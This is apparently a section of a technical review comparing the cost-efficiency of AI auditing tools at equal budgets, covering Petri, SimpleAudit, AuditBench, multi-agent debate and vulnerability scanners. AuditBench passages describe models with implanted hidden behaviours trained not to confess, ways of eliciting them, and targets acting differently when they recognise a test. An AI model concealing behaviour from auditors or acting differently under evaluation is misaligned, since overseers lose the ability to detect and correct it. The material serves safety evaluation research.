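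Gautam and colleagues show how much the choice of roles can matter. They compared SimpleAudit with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. Both tools have an auditor, a target and a judge, and both used the same scenarios and the same locally run models. The researchers have an interest in the result because they built SimpleAudit, but they report the tokens for each role. The figures here are averages per run.

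| Role | Petri | SimpleAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 467,000 | 144,000 |
| Target | 111,000 | 201,000 |
| Judge | 139,000 | 77,000 |
| Total | 717,000 | 422,000 |

Petri used 1.7 times as many tokens as SimpleAudit in total and 3.2 times as many for the auditor, which can use tools and rereads a growing record of its work. SimpleAudit used almost twice as many as Petri for the target, because it runs a fixed number of turns in every scenario. Counting only the auditor's tokens would exaggerate Petri's extra token use, while counting only the target's would make Petri appear to use fewer tokens than SimpleAudit.

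We also can't tell from the total which tool costs more money. About 306,000 of the tokens that Petri's auditor used were cached input, which is cheap. If all the roles ran on Claude Opus 4.7 at the prices given earlier, and we leave out the charge for storing text in the cache, Petri's auditor would cost about $1.18 per run and SimpleAudit's about $0.88. That gap is much smaller than the gap in token counts. On the same assumptions, a whole SimpleAudit run would cost about $3.59 if none of its input came from the cache, and a Petri run would cost between $2.43 and $4.65, depending on how much of the target's text was output. Petri could therefore cost more or less than SimpleAudit, and Gautam and colleagues warn that prices could shift the comparison in either direction.

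Petri's extra tokens may be useful, because Petri is meant to discover unexpected behaviour, while SimpleAudit is meant to give repeatable scores. Both tools could tell ordinary models apart from versions whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed, but Petri was designed for a much broader task.

### One-off and recurring costs

Some audits need a lot of preparation that later audits can reuse. The test by Miao and colleagues checks whether a service that resells access to language models provides the model it advertises. The auditor sends the service five simple prompts, such as a request to choose a number or a colour from a list, 50 times each. Different models tend to give different answers, so the auditor compares the frequency of each answer with a stored record from a trusted source, usually the model's official provider.

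Each audit takes 250 requests, and the stored record takes 5,000, or 1,000 for each question. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, an audit costs $0.048 and the record costs $0.96, so the average cost per audit after *m* audits is 0.96/*m* + 0.048 dollars. That is about $1.01 if the auditor does only one audit, just under $0.10 after 20 audits and less than $0.06 after 100. The test is very cheap at any of these prices, but a study that reported only the $0.048 would understate the cost of doing only one audit by a factor of 21.

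The amount of preparation depends on what the auditor wants to know. The record covers one advertised model, and the auditor has to collect a new record if the official version changes its behaviour. To identify which model a dishonest service used instead, the auditor needs a record for every candidate, which comes to 80,000 requests for the 16 models in the study. *API-TAIL*, the substitution test described earlier, sends a similar number of requests per audit but requires the auditor to have a copy of the advertised model. A comparison based only on requests would leave out the hardware for that copy.

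### AuditBench

Several of these problems arise together in AuditBench, a collection of test models by Sheshadri and colleagues. It contains 56 models with 14 implanted behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes four versions of each behaviour. All the models in the main experiments are based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

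The investigator is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most experiments it has one additional tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. Another model checks whether any guess describes the implanted behaviour. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, so every success rate comes from 896 investigations.

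The 25,000-token limit excludes tool outputs. It therefore doesn't count the target's replies, which reach the investigator through a tool, or any work a tool does before returning a result. In an earlier summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues described the limit as a number of turns and gave the default agent's success rate as about 37%. The paper gives 35.5%, but it also reports retraining some of the targets, so the difference may be unrelated to the limit.

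| Additional tool | Success rate | Extra work outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | None |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% | Little, since the tool handles one prompt at a time |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | For each call, a helper model writes 20 or 100 prompts and the target answers all of them |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | The same |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | The same |
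| Results from Petri | 30.9% | About 318 conversations with each target beforehand |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | A second reply to each message, with the target's internal activity altered |

With text completion, the target continues raw text, such as the beginning of a letter, outside the usual chat format. This can bring out things it has learned to hide in conversation. Prefilling means writing the start of the target's reply, and user sampling means having the target write the user's next message. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, the investigator only has to give a hint about what to explore, and the helper model, also Claude Haiku 4.5, turns the hint into a batch of prompts.

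In a large batch, the target writes 100 replies of up to 128 tokens each, or up to 12,800 tokens in total. Two such batches can exceed the investigator's allowance of 25,000 tokens, but neither the target's tokens nor the helper's count towards it. Measuring wall-clock time would also miss much of the extra work, because the tool collects the replies in parallel. By the rule of thumb, 12,800 tokens take about 1.8 quadrillion operations on a model with 70 billion parameters. We can't calculate the number of operations for the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size.

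Scaffolded text completion raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points over the default agent. The extra samples may account for part of the gain, just as plain repetition raised the success rates in red teaming. But the paper has no control agent that received the same number of replies from the target, so we don't know how much the extra samples contributed.

Another plausible explanation is that the helper writes more varied prompts than the investigator would. The scaffolded tool may also get more use, since the investigator never called the plain text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The benefit also depended strongly on the target. On models trained with invented documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs, depending on how the researchers had trained them not to confess. On models trained with conversations and the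 stronger method of concealment, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points, although the large batches were available there too. Models trained on documents may be more likely to reproduce their contents when continuing a text, whereas models trained on conversations have less such material to reproduce.

The paper comes closest to equal sampling in a separate test without the investigator. For most tools, the researchers collected 50 outputs from each target and asked a model to guess the behaviour from those alone. For text completion, they had the target continue the word "Dear" 50 times. This test covers only the plain tools, not the scaffolded ones, so it can't explain the 22.5 points. But it suggests a simple control. The investigator could be given 100 continuations of "Dear" at a time, as many samples as in a large batch, without the helper model. Another useful control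 would be a tool that sends ordinary chat messages in batches of 100, since the researchers built scaffolded versions of the other techniques but not of plain chat.

The results with Petri suggest that more sampling doesn't always help. The researchers ran Petri on each target with 106 standard scenarios, three times each, which produced about 318 conversations per target of up to 15 turns. A judge model scored them all, and the investigator could read summaries and full transcripts of the 50 most suspicious. The investigator succeeded 30.9% of the time with this material, compared with 35.5% for the default agent, which started with none.

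Many of the standard scenarios give the target an opportunity for sabotage, which has little to do with most of the implanted behaviours. The Petri results did help with some behaviours, such as the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, where the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the results and 17 without. But for a strong concern about animal welfare, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 runs with the results, compared with 60 without. Investigators that had read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent, and half of them used some of those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The large amount of earlier work seems to have replaced some of the investigator's own exploration.

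The benchmark also understates how much of this preparation a single audit would need. All 16 investigations of a target shared the same 318 Petri conversations, or about 20 per investigation, but someone auditing one new model once would have to run all 318. By contrast, later users can skip some of the work of developing the tools. To decide how strongly to steer the targets, for example, the researchers tried nine strengths with 20 questions on 12 models, which took 2,160 replies for each kind of steering. Later users can adopt the chosen strength without repeating those tests, as long as it also suits their model.

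## Comparing auditors at equal budgets

Once researchers have chosen which resource to equalise, they can compare auditors in four main ways. They can set the same cap for every auditor, make every auditor use the same amount, give extra passes to the auditor that uses less, or work out from finished runs what each auditor would have found under a lower cap. These designs can produce different results for the same auditors because each leaves something uncontrolled.

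| Design | What is equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Common cap | The most each auditor may spend | What each one actually spends |
| Equal realised spend | What each auditor actually spends | Whether each one would have chosen to spend that much |
| Extra passes | Total spend, approximately | The number of passes and the way the results are combined |
| Replay with a lower cap | The cap that researchers apply to finished runs | How each auditor would have planned under that cap |

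### A common cap

The researcher chooses a limit, such as $30 per program, and runs every auditor on the same material. An auditor has to stop when it reaches the limit, and the researcher scores what it has reported by then.

Software testers have long compared tools by giving them equal time. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to another program to make it crash, and researchers often compare fuzzers by running each one on the same program for the same number of hours. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) recommended running several 24-hour trials per fuzzer, because chance affects the results. Time suits fuzzers because a fuzzer normally runs until someone stops it, so equal time on identical machines means roughly equal computation. A language-model agent can stop before it reaches its cap, so two agents with the same cap can use very different amounts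 of computation.

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents on ten models the same cap of 5 million tokens and ten hours. (An output token counted as two tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of one.) Each agent had to label millions of items. In one of the three tasks, it had to estimate the probability that a language model had written each of 5.6 million documents. Reading every item with the agent's own model would have far exceeded the cap, so the agent had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small classifier. Each model had two runs per task, for a total of 60 runs.

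Some agents used very little of their budgets. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file with millions of items, saw the first 49 lines and mistook them for the whole file, so it labelled 49 items and finished with almost 4.95 million tokens left. Sonnet 5 used 4.68 million tokens in one run and 1 million in another on the same task. The average cost of a run varied even more, from $0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $29.02 for Opus 5, partly because the models have different prices.

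A common cap suits a buyer who wants to know how well each auditor performs within a given budget. But the auditor with the best score may simply have used more of that budget, so a study should report actual spending as well as the cap. In this experiment, Opus 5 had the best overall score and closed 42% of the gap between uninformative and perfect answers. GLM 5.3 Flash closed 39% for $0.81 per run, while Opus 5 cost over 35 times as much.

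### Equal realised spend

To equalise what auditors actually spend, a researcher can first run each one on a few targets and measure its average spending. The researcher then adjusts a setting, such as the number of turns, until the averages match, and prevents the auditors from finishing early. The researcher still has to measure spending in the full experiment, because the first runs only provide an estimate.

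Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to match spending across audits run with Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and acts it out with the target model. The target may recognise the situation as a test and behave differently from how it would in real use. To make this less likely, they developed critique refinement. Each time the auditor acts, it drafts four actions, revises each one twice using criticism from a copy of the target, and continues with the version that the copy judges most like real use.

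This takes far more resources than an ordinary audit, so they also gave the ordinary auditor a larger budget. The auditor had 235 turns instead of 30, could go back and try a different approach, and couldn't end the audit before its turns ran out. The median audit contained five to nine separate attempts, or branches, depending on the target.

The longer audits drew out more misconduct. For all three target models, the branch that scored highest for concerning behaviour outscored the audit with critique refinement. But the refined audits were more realistic. Sonnet 4.6 ranked them as more realistic than a transcript of real use in 28% of comparisons, compared with 18% for the most realistic branch of the longer audits.

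The costs didn't match, though. The longer audits cost 0.73 times as much as the refined ones when the target was Sonnet 4.6, 0.59 times for Opus 4.8 and 0.81 times for GPT-5.5. When the cost of the refined audits is adjusted for caching, the longer audits are estimated to have cost more, at about 1.3 times as much for the two Claude models and 1.1 times for GPT-5.5.

A comparison between unequal budgets can still support a conclusion if the difference is in the right direction. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for multi-agent systems that also works for auditors. A high-budget method can be called better than an alternative only if the alternative used at least as much. To show that the high-budget method is no better, it is enough to find an alternative that used no more and did at least as well.

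By the measured costs, the longer audits were cheaper than the refined audits and still drew out more concerning behaviour, so extra money can't explain their lead. Their lower realism is less conclusive, because the unspent 19 to 41% could have paid for more branches. By the corrected costs, the longer audits were more expensive, which makes their lower realism more convincing and their lead on concerning behaviour less so. Running the longer audits at two lengths, one clearly cheaper than the refined audits and one clearly more expensive, would settle whether budget explains either difference.

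The choice of branch also affects the result. If a judge makes random errors, the highest of eight scores will usually be too high, even when all eight branches are equally good. Ahlqvist and colleagues avoided this problem for realism by using one set of real transcripts to choose the branch and another to score it. For concerning behaviour, they chose the branch by the same score that they reported, so part of its lead may come from lucky scores. (The chosen branches were also three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which gave the target more opportunities to misbehave.)

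### Extra passes for the cheaper method

A researcher can also leave both auditors as they are and run the cheaper one more often:

1. Measure the average cost of one pass for each auditor, in the chosen resource.
2. Divide the expensive auditor's cost by the cheaper one's to get the number of passes. If the answer isn't a whole number, test the whole numbers on either side.
3. Run the cheaper auditor that many times, with a fresh start each time.
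4. Combine the results by a rule chosen in advance, and include the cost of combining them.
5. Compare the combined result with the expensive auditor's result.

In the invented example, A can run three passes if it matches B's spending, or ten if it matches B's token use, and those ten cost $100. Extra passes can't equalise the waiting time, because one pass of A takes longer than B's whole audit.

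### Debate against independent answers

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A debate with three agents and three rounds produces nine answers, so it should be compared with nine independent answers from the same model rather than one.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) makes this comparison with 23 fairly small open models. A majority vote decided the final answer for both the debate and the nine independent answers. This table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

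| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. It had no clear advantage over nine independent answers on any task, and it did worse on the common-sense questions. Most of its benefit came from the first exchange of answers. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two and then stayed about the same.

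Debate generated only 1.06 times as many tokens as the independent answers, but it used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long, because the agents had to read each other's answers in every later round. With as many total tokens as debate used, the independent method could have produced about 30 answers instead of nine. The independent answers did at least as well as debate while using less of every measured resource. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, that is enough to conclude that debate brought no gain on these tasks.

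Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as a debate. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each agent reads the others' answers from the previous round, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the answers in the debate, and the second counts the cost of reading other agents' answers. For five agents and three rounds, the formula gives 15 + 40r. If the model writes half the tokens, a fair opponent is a vote among 35 independent answers, although the debate itself contains only 15.

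Hidden limits on text length can also distort an equal-budget comparison. In their first runs, Ferreira and colleagues found that debate scored 1.84 points lower than independent answers. Five of the models wrote such long reasoning that the debate filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The agents then had no room to answer, and their empty answers were marked wrong. When the researchers repeated these runs with a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. On the hardest questions, a limit on answer length instead put the independent answers at a disadvantage. Auditing agents also build up long records of their work, so anyone comparing them should check whether any ran out of room.

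Other studies of debate reached conflicting results, partly because they used different baselines. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a single answer from one agent, but in 53 of these its lead disappeared when it was compared with several independent answers instead. Most of those 53 leads over a single answer were small enough to be due to chance.

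One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows why the baseline matters. A debate among five agents answered 71.5% of questions correctly, which was better than a single agent (67.0%) but worse than a vote on five independent answers (74.7%). Those five answers were the ones the agents gave before the debate began, so voting on them and skipping the debate would have used less compute and been more accurate.

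A few of the studies were more favourable to multi-agent systems. Wunderlich and colleagues found a 2-point advantage at comparable cost, but tested only two configurations. Ke and colleagues reported that their method beat their own baselines by 8.9 points, but in a later audit it was 2.4 points behind. Tran and Kiela equalised the number of reasoning tokens and found an average difference close to zero. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical checks of claims about multi-agent systems, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that their average doesn't represent the whole literature.

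Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested a small Llama model on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. A vote on 16 independent answers got 58.1% right and used fewer tokens than a debate among five agents, which got 56.7% right. All five agents ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, while five independent answers agreed on a wrong one for 2.4%. If auditors behave the same way, agreement among agents that have talked to each other is weaker evidence of a real fault than agreement among independent passes.

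Communication might help more when each agent has different information, as when several agents read different parts of a program. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, each agent saw only some of the evidence needed to choose among four candidates. Agents that debated chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, compared with 1% for a vote on 30 independent answers that used almost as many tokens. But random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and agents that received messages about unrelated problems did better than those that received real messages. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly in 92.5% of cases, using only 777 tokens. Dividing the relevant material among several agents can therefore be a mistake when it all fits into one agent's context.

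These experiments mostly used questions with a single correct answer, so they don't show whether debate helps auditors find faults. Ten independent code audits can each find different faults, and a majority vote would discard any fault that only one audit found. To test debate fairly, researchers would need to give a debating group and a set of independent audits the same total number of tokens, then compare the faults found and the false alarms. Anthropic's search with 45 coordinated agents didn't meet this condition, because the token budgets were unequal.

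### Several cheap scans against one expensive scan

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) tested whether several scans by a small model can replace one scan by a larger model. Their system, BugStone-E2E, learns patterns from past security fixes and uses them to find suspicious places in a program's code. A language model then checks whether each place contains a flaw.

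They ran the system on an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library for Python. The early steps picked out the same 8,115 places every time, so any differences came from the model's judgement. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged them ten times and the larger GPT-5.5 once. The figures for five runs in this table are calculated from the paper's averages.

| | GPT-5-mini, 1 run | GPT-5-mini, 5 runs | GPT-5-mini, 10 runs | GPT-5.5, 1 run |
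|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $161 | $805 | $1,610 | $900 |
| Tokens | 723 million | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | 309 million |
| Different places reported | 134 | 208 | 243 | 127 |
| Share of GPT-5.5's findings covered | 78% | Not stated | 97–99% | 100% |

Ten runs of the small model cost much more than one run of GPT-5.5, so the 97 to 99% isn't an equal-budget result. About 5.6 runs of the small model cost $900, so the fair comparison uses its result at five to six runs.

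We can estimate the coverage of five small-model runs from how the model's findings accumulated. On average, three runs reported 184 different places, five reported 208 and ten reported 243, so the fourth and fifth runs added about 12 new places each and the next five added about 7 each. Because each run adds fewer new places than the one before, a sixth would add between 7 and 12. Five runs therefore already cover 91 to 95% of what another small run would report. GPT-5.5's findings overlap with those of one small run about as much as two small runs overlap with each other (78% and 79%). If this similarity holds for more runs, five small runs would also cover over 90% of GPT-5.5's findings, for $95 less.

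The result is quite different at equal token budgets. One run of GPT-5-mini used more than twice as many tokens as one run of GPT-5.5, so the smaller model would get less than half a run for each run of GPT-5.5.

Wu and colleagues conclude that several runs of the small model give better coverage than one run of the large model for the same money. That is plausible for the number of places reported, but none of these findings are confirmed faults, because the experiment stopped before the step in which BugStone-E2E runs the program to try to trigger the suspected flaws. An auditor can also cover more of another model's findings simply by reporting more places. One that flagged all 8,115 places would cover 100% of GPT-5.5's findings but would be useless because it wouldn't narrow the search for faults.

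In scans of 14 other projects, the system tried to confirm 2,125 findings and obtained evidence from the running program for 644 of them, or 30%. It rejected 1,099 and couldn't settle the remaining 382. The share could be different in Pillow, and it could differ between the two models. The places that only one of the ten small runs reported may be less reliable than the 56 that appeared in every run.

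The paper includes one small test of the Pillow scans against known vulnerabilities. Maintainers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in this version, but only five were among the 8,115 places. A typical run of the small model reported one of the five, while the ten runs together reported four. This suggests that repeated passes help, but five vulnerabilities are too few to measure the benefit well. The early steps had missed or discarded the other 16, so more runs of either model would not find them.

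In a different experiment with more known faults, Wu and colleagues compared BugStone-E2E with other auditing tools on an old version of wolfSSL, a library for encrypted communication. BugStone-E2E with GPT-5-mini found 33 of 64 vulnerabilities that the maintainers later disclosed, and OpenAI's tool with GPT-5.5 found 22. But each tool ran with its default settings instead of a matched budget, so the result doesn't show which would find more for the same money. Running both models within BugStone-E2E on wolfSSL, with about $900 for each, would compare them at equal cost on the larger set of known faults.

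### Replaying finished runs with a lower cap

Testing an auditor separately at ten different caps would be expensive. A replay uses one set of runs for all of them:

1. Run each auditor with a high cap, and record how much it has spent each time it reports a fault.
2. Choose a lower cap, b.
3. Go through the finished runs and count a known fault as found only if the auditor reported it before spending more than b. Count every other fault as missed.
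4. Calculate the detection rate for each run, and average these rates to get D(b).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other values of b.

If an auditor writes all its findings in one report at the end, a replay gives it no credit at any cap below the total it used, even if it found most of the faults early.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by government AI institutes from several countries, replays finished runs, as does the cost-aware study by Kassianik and colleagues. The tasks were hacking puzzles rather than audits. Two unnamed models, E and F, attempted each puzzle ten times with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and further runs had a cap of 5 million. The researchers then simulated caps from 10,000 to 5 million tokens, counting an attempt as a success only if it had originally succeeded using no more tokens than the simulated cap.

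A larger budget made almost no difference to Model E's success rate, even though about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder set of puzzles had reached the token limit. The model often got stuck, and in 28.9% of its attempts it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. Seah and colleagues conclude that both models had passed the point of diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

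A replay can reliably test only caps below the original one, because a run that stopped at 2.5 million tokens doesn't show what would have happened at 4 million. Seah and colleagues pooled the runs from both experiments, so their curve may understate the benefit of caps above 2.5 million. The runs that had 5 million tokens are better evidence, and their success rate was no higher either.

More attempts would probably have helped more than longer ones. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, Model E solved 39 in some but not all of its ten attempts, and Model F solved 45 that way. A user with 5 million tokens might do better with several short attempts than with one long one. A replay that only varies the cap on a single attempt can't test this, but researchers could use the same records to simulate several shorter attempts.

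### Whether auditors plan for the cap

A replay can be unfair because the auditor didn't know about the lower cap. Suppose an auditor has $30 and spends the first $12 reading the whole program before it tests anything. In a replay with a $10 cap, it finds nothing. If it had known about the cap, it might have gone straight to the riskiest files and found several faults. An auditor that starts testing immediately would look better in the replay, even if it would have lost a real contest at $10.

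How much this matters depends on how well agents manage a budget they know about. In Sonthalia and colleagues' experiment, the agents knew their token cap, could check how much was left, and had been warned that the run would end when they reached it. Even so, 21 of the 60 runs reached the cap, and eight of those hadn't delivered a complete set of answers. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor its budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of items one at a time and soon used up its tokens.

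Sonthalia and colleagues repeated all 21 runs with the same stated cap but without stopping the agents when they reached it. This changed little overall. In the original experiment, 48 of the 60 runs did clearly worse than the same model labelling a sample of items one by one, and with the repeated runs, 47 did.

Some agents improved a lot, though, including on the task of detecting AI-written text. The score is the probability that the agent's detector rates a random AI-written document higher than a random human-written one, so guessing scores 0.5. Opus 5's score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, and GPT 5.6 Sol's rose from 0.500, the score for delivering nothing, to 0.800. A comparison that stops agents at the cap therefore measures budget management as well as detection ability. That is appropriate if the cap will also apply in real use, but misleading if users can extend the budget when an agent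 has almost finished.

The repeated runs probably exaggerate the benefit of removing the cap. The researchers repeated only the 21 runs that had reached the cap, many of which had gone badly. Because each repeat was a new attempt, some would probably have gone better even with the cap in place. Repeating the same 21 runs with the cap would show how much of the improvement was luck.

A similar check would show whether a replay is fair to a particular auditor. The researcher could run the auditor again on a few targets with a real $10 cap that it knows about, then compare the faults it finds with those in the replay at $10. If the auditor finds more faults in the new runs, it can adapt its plan to the cap, and the replay underestimates what it can find for $10. If it finds fewer, knowing about the cap may have made it less effective.

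## Dividing detections by the work spent

Equal-budget comparisons usually require new runs. Researchers who only have results from finished runs with different budgets can instead divide each auditor's detections by its workload, which can be measured in dollars, tokens, running time or the hours people spend checking reports.

In the invented example, Auditor A found 40 of the 100 planted faults for $10, and Auditor B found 60 for $30. Four figures follow from this:

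| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detections per dollar | 40 ÷ 10 and 60 ÷ 30 | 4 for A, 2 for B |
| Ratio of the two rates | 4 ÷ 2 | 2.0 in A's favour |
| Cost per detection | 10 ÷ 40 and 30 ÷ 60 | $0.25 for A, $0.50 for B |
| Incremental cost per detection | (30 − 10) ÷ (60 − 40) | $1.00 |

The first three rows all show the same fact, that A finds twice as many faults per dollar. The incremental cost is what a user pays for each extra fault found by choosing B over A. B finds 20 more faults at $1 each, four times A's average cost per fault. If A and B are the only options, a user who values a fault at $5 should choose B, because the extra faults cost $20 and are worth $100. They would be worth only $16 to a user who values a fault at 80 cents, who should therefore choose A.

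### How precise the ratio is

A standard formula gives a margin of error for the ratio of two rates. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/40 + 1/60), or about 0.204, where 40 and 60 are the numbers of faults found. For a 95% interval, we divide and multiply the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.204), or about 1.49, so the ratio of 2.0 has an interval from 1.34 to 2.98. This factor depends only on the counts, so it also applies to the per-token ratio of 6.7, which has an interval from 4.5 to 9.9.

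The formula assumes that faults turn up independently, at a steady rate, from an unlimited supply. But there are only 100 faults, so A could not keep finding 4 per dollar for $30, which would require 120 faults. The limited supply also makes the counts less variable. If each auditor is equally likely to find any of the faults, and finds each one independently, the standard error falls to 0.147 and the interval narrows to between 1.50 and 2.67.

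Finds are often not independent, though, and this can matter more. Suppose each mistake appears in four places because a programmer copied it, and an auditor that notices one copy notices all four. A has then made 10 separate discoveries and B has made 15. By the original formula, the standard error doubles and the interval runs from 0.90 to 4.45, so we could no longer be confident that A is more efficient.

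A safer method is to test both auditors on many programs and use a bootstrap. The researcher draws programs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculates the ratio, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Each draw keeps a program's faults together, so the interval accounts for dependence between them. The method doesn't work with only one program, as in the invented example.

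### Similar rates with very different totals

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own code auditor, REVELIO, with three general coding agents on 100 programs. REVELIO uses a cheap model to suggest possible memory errors and a stronger one to build an input that triggers each error. Every program had one known vulnerability, and the researchers directed all the auditors to the file that contained it. The auditors also found other vulnerabilities. The last two columns here are calculated from the published figures.

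| Auditor | Vulnerabilities found | Known ones found | Cost per vulnerability | Total cost | Cost per known one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorcar | 31 | 31 | $6.27 | $194 | $6.27 |
| Codex | 39 | 39 | $8.96 | $349 | $8.96 |
| Claude Code | 55 | 53 | $16.20 | $891 | $16.81 |
| REVELIO | 175 | 69 | $9.10 | $1,593 | $23.08 |

REVELIO spent about eight times as much as Sorcar in total, so Hou and colleagues' description of the costs as similar is roughly true only per vulnerability. Sorcar found 1.45 times as many vulnerabilities per dollar, with a rough interval from 0.99 to 2.13. REVELIO's 144 additional vulnerabilities cost $9.71 each, close to its average. That is good value for anyone who wants to find as many as possible, unless repeated runs of Sorcar would have found them for less.

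The ranking also depends on which detections count. REVELIO costs less per vulnerability than Claude Code when all detections count, but more than any other auditor when only known vulnerabilities count. Counting all detections seems fairer here because the researchers confirmed each one by running the program. Without that check, a benchmark's known faults may be the only ones a researcher can score reliably.

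### Average and incremental cost

Incremental ratios come from health economics, where planners divide a limited budget among treatments and tests. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* (1977) proposed the ratio of net costs to net health benefits as an index for setting priorities. Detsky and Naglie's *A Clinician's Guide to Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* recommends calculating the extra cost per extra unit of benefit when a treatment is both better and more expensive than the alternative.

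In a well-known example from 1975, Neuhauser and Lewicki studied repeated screening for colon cancer. The American Cancer Society recommended testing for blood in the stool six times. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, reproduces Neuhauser and Lewicki's figures for 10,000 people, 72 of whom have cancer. Each test detects a cancer with probability 11/12, and repeated tests are assumed to be independent.

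| Number of tests | Cancers found | Average cost per cancer found | Cost per extra cancer found by the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | 71.5 | $1,507 | $5,492 |
| 3 | 71.96 | $1,811 | $49,150 |
| 6 | 72.00 | $2,441 | $47,104,652 |

The sixth test costs $12,494 for the whole group and finds about 0.0003 additional cancers, or $47 million per additional cancer. The average cost makes a programme of six tests look reasonable because it spreads the cost of the later tests over the 66 cancers that the first test found. Baker reports that the American Cancer Society reduced its recommended number of tests after the article came out.

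Brown and Burrows (1990) dispute the $47 million figure in *The sixth stool guaiac test*, calling it the "$47 Million that never was". The figure depends heavily on the assumption that every cancer is equally easy to detect. If the test instead always found 64 of the cancers and found each of the other eight only a quarter of the time, the first test would still find 66 on average, but the sixth would find 0.47 additional cancers, at about $26,000 each.

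Cost estimates for repeated audit passes depend on the same assumption, so researchers should run the later passes and count the new faults.

### The cheapest model solved 9% of the challenges

The cost-aware study by Kassianik and colleagues gives dollar figures for AI agents on 39 hacking challenges. Each agent attempted every challenge three times, which made 117 attempts for most models. An attempt counted as failed if it exceeded its spending cap.

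The published cost per solved challenge is about three times the cost per successful attempt, because the study divides the cost of all three attempts at each challenge by the average number of challenges solved in one round of 39. Claude Opus 4.8's run cost $94.58, but 39 attempts capped at $2.10 each could cost at most about $82, so the total must cover all three rounds. The last column of this table divides the total by the number of successful attempts instead, which leaves the order of the models unchanged.

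| Model | Cap per attempt | Successful attempts | Total cost | Published cost per solve | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 11 | $1.55 | $0.42 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 89 | $30.43 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 110 | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 93 | $40.66 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 101 | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
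| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 89 | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has by far the lowest cost per success, at 14 cents, but it succeeded in only 9.4% of its attempts. It refused the other 106, and a refusal costs almost nothing, so that figure is very little evidence of what the remaining challenges would cost to solve. GPT-5.5 cost $40.92 more and succeeded 99 more times, so each additional success cost 41 cents, a price worth paying if most of the challenges need to be solved.

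(Kassianik and colleagues ran Sol again after OpenAI had verified their account, and its success rate was 87.2%. They caution that other things may also have changed between the two runs.)

Spending more on a single model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, brought diminishing returns. Raising its cap from $0.80 to $2.10 cost an extra $18.45 and produced 12 more successes. Each extra success cost $1.54, about four and a half times the 34-cent average under the lower cap. In the published units, that is about $4.60 per extra solve, compared with $1.03 before. The average cost per success under the higher cap is only 48 cents, which greatly understates the cost of the extra successes.

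The lower-cap result comes from replaying the original runs. This matters less here than it might, because the agents had no information about either cap and couldn't have planned for it. The cost of each extra success is still uncertain. DeepSeek's success rate rose by 10.3 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 17.1). That interval corresponds to about 5 to 20 extra successes. If we treat the extra spending as fixed, each one cost between about $0.90 and $3.70.

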